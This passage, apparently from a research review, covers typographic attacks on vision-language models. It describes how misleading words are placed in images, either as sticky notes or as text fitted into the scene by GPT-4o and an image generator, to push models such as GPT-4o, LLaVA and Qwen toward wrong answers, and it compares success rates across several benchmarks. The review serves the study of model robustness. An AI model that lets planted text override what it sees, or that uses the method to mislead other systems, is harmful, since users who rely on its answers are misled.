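The words on the sticky notes were unrelated to the objects, so a model could do well just by rejecting answers that make no sense. GPT-4o's 3 percent override rate on this test is therefore weak evidence that good models had nearly solved the problem by 2024.

Cao and colleagues tested misleading text that blends into the scene. For each picture and question, they used GPT-4o to choose wording that pointed to a wrong answer and a surface where writing might naturally appear, such as a wall. An image generator then drew the text into the scene. For comparison, they also put plain text in the centre or margin of the same pictures.

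The table shows the percentage of wrong answers. The first four rows use TypoD's questions, which offer two options, so a wrong answer is the one written in the image. The last two rows use open questions. Cao and colleagues call all the figures attack success rates, but GPT-4o gives wrong answers 47.1 percent of the time on driving scenes with no added text, so the figures for open questions must include ordinary mistakes.

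| Questions | GPT-4o: no text | GPT-4o: centred text | GPT-4o: fitted text | LLaVA-1.5: no text | LLaVA-1.5: centred text | LLaVA-1.5: fitted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.2 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 43.8 | 39.4 |
| Visual attributes | 3.1 | 10.8 | 14.9 | 10.8 | 19.5 | 28.2 |
| Counting | 2.4 | 6.8 | 15.3 | 16.3 | 46.1 | 65.0 |
| Everyday knowledge | 6.6 | 26.0 | 39.0 | 9.7 | 42.9 | 44.3 |
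| Driving scenes, open | 47.1 | 50.9 | 73.4 | 65.6 | 68.3 | 80.0 |
| General photographs, open | 35.6 | 39.8 | 52.4 | 27.4 | 32.6 | 55.4 |

GPT-4o did well on objects. Fitting the text to the scene raised its override rate from 6.4 to 7.8 percent, which is within sampling error. This only partly tests plausible words, because TypoD picks the wrong object at random. The word can therefore be an unlikely description of the image, such as "cockroach" for a rabbit, even when the sign looks natural.

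GPT-4o did much worse on everyday knowledge, where it chose the written answer 39 percent of the time. Fitting the text to the scene made the clearest difference on the open questions. On driving scenes, centred text raised GPT-4o's error rate by 4 points, and fitted text raised it by 26. The wording could change as well as the placement, so the two effects are hard to separate. Some of the text may also have been fair evidence about what was happening in the scene.

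MiniGPT-v2, an older open assistant, misidentified the object in 21 percent of the pictures without text and 53 percent of those with fitted text. Its listed rates for attributes match those for counting in all four conditions, so one set is probably a copying error.

Two features of the method could inflate the rates. The image generator may have damaged some of the visual evidence while adding the text. The planner also saw the right answer before choosing what to write, and text in a real room would rarely be chosen so carefully. But when Cao and colleagues printed some of the texts and photographed them in real places, the photographs still misled GPT-4o.

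*QuISE* extends the comparison to later models. It reports percentage accuracy on the handwritten sticky notes, on pictures made with Cao and colleagues' method, and on pictures made with Qraitem and colleagues' methods, where the misleading text often names something similar to the true answer.

| Assistant | Sticky notes | Text fitted to the scene | Misleading text of the kind Qraitem and colleagues used |
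|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1 | 86.8 | 54.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9 | 72.3 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7 | 71.9 | 17.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7 | 59.3 | 4.5 |

GPT-4.1-mini was almost perfect on the sticky notes but wrong on nearly half of the pictures in the last column. Those pictures are harder even without misleading text, because the questions are about things like aircraft models. But accuracy rose to 76.7 percent when irrelevant words replaced the misleading text, so the misleading text caused at least about 22 points of the loss.

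LLaVA's results suggest that progress on one kind of text may not carry over to another. LLaVA-OneVision-8B did far better on sticky notes than earlier LLaVA models of similar size. But its 11.3 percent in the last column is no better than the 10 to 18 percent that LLaVA-1.5 scored in Qraitem and colleagues' tests with similar class names and descriptions. The mix of texts may differ between the studies, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

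RIO-Bench offers a cleaner test, because only the printed word changes. From Qwen2.5-VL-7B to Qwen3-VL-8B, the relative loss of accuracy fell from 26 to 20 percent when the word was distant from the true class and from 40 to 31 percent when it was close, a reduction of a little under a quarter in each case. If the newer model had learned to reject only unlikely words, the loss would have fallen mainly for distant words.

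So at least one newer release became more resistant to both plausible and implausible words. Nobody seems to have run the same test on two generations of GPT, Claude or Gemini, so most of the progress in those families could still be on easy cases.

### Easy questions for current models

The best evidence about mistakes in current models comes from a broader test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), which gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in families of four close variants, and many involve pictures. The researchers, who work at Google, kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore favours known weak spots, so its error rates are probably higher than those for easy questions in general.

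The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on that measure, at 92.4 percent (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

A small error rate on each question is enough to produce most of this drop. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get four answers in a row right about 89 percent of the time:

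0.97⁴ = 0.885

If GPT-4o follows the word on 3.2 percent of sticky notes, and its errors are independent, it would follow the word in at least one of four photographs about 12 percent of the time. The true figure would be lower if all four photographs showed the same object and word, since errors tend to recur on the same combinations, as Westerhoff and colleagues found. Nearly all published override rates come from one answer per picture, so they are weak evidence of how consistently a model resists a given word.

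Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers in the exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. But a model can misread a picture without believing a word over it. Kelly and colleagues show two example pictures, and neither has a word that contradicts an object. The question about one of them is how many mugs have no steam rising from them.

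The other, which is closer to the subject, shows a neon sign in several colours and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. A model has to read the words to find the right letters and then report their colours, much as in an ink-colour test. The correct answer is green, yellow, white, blue and blue, and several models got it wrong. They may have picked the wrong letter or misjudged its colour, and either mistake can happen without the word's meaning overriding the picture. Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of the questions, so outsiders can't check whether the rest include a real conflict between a word and an object.
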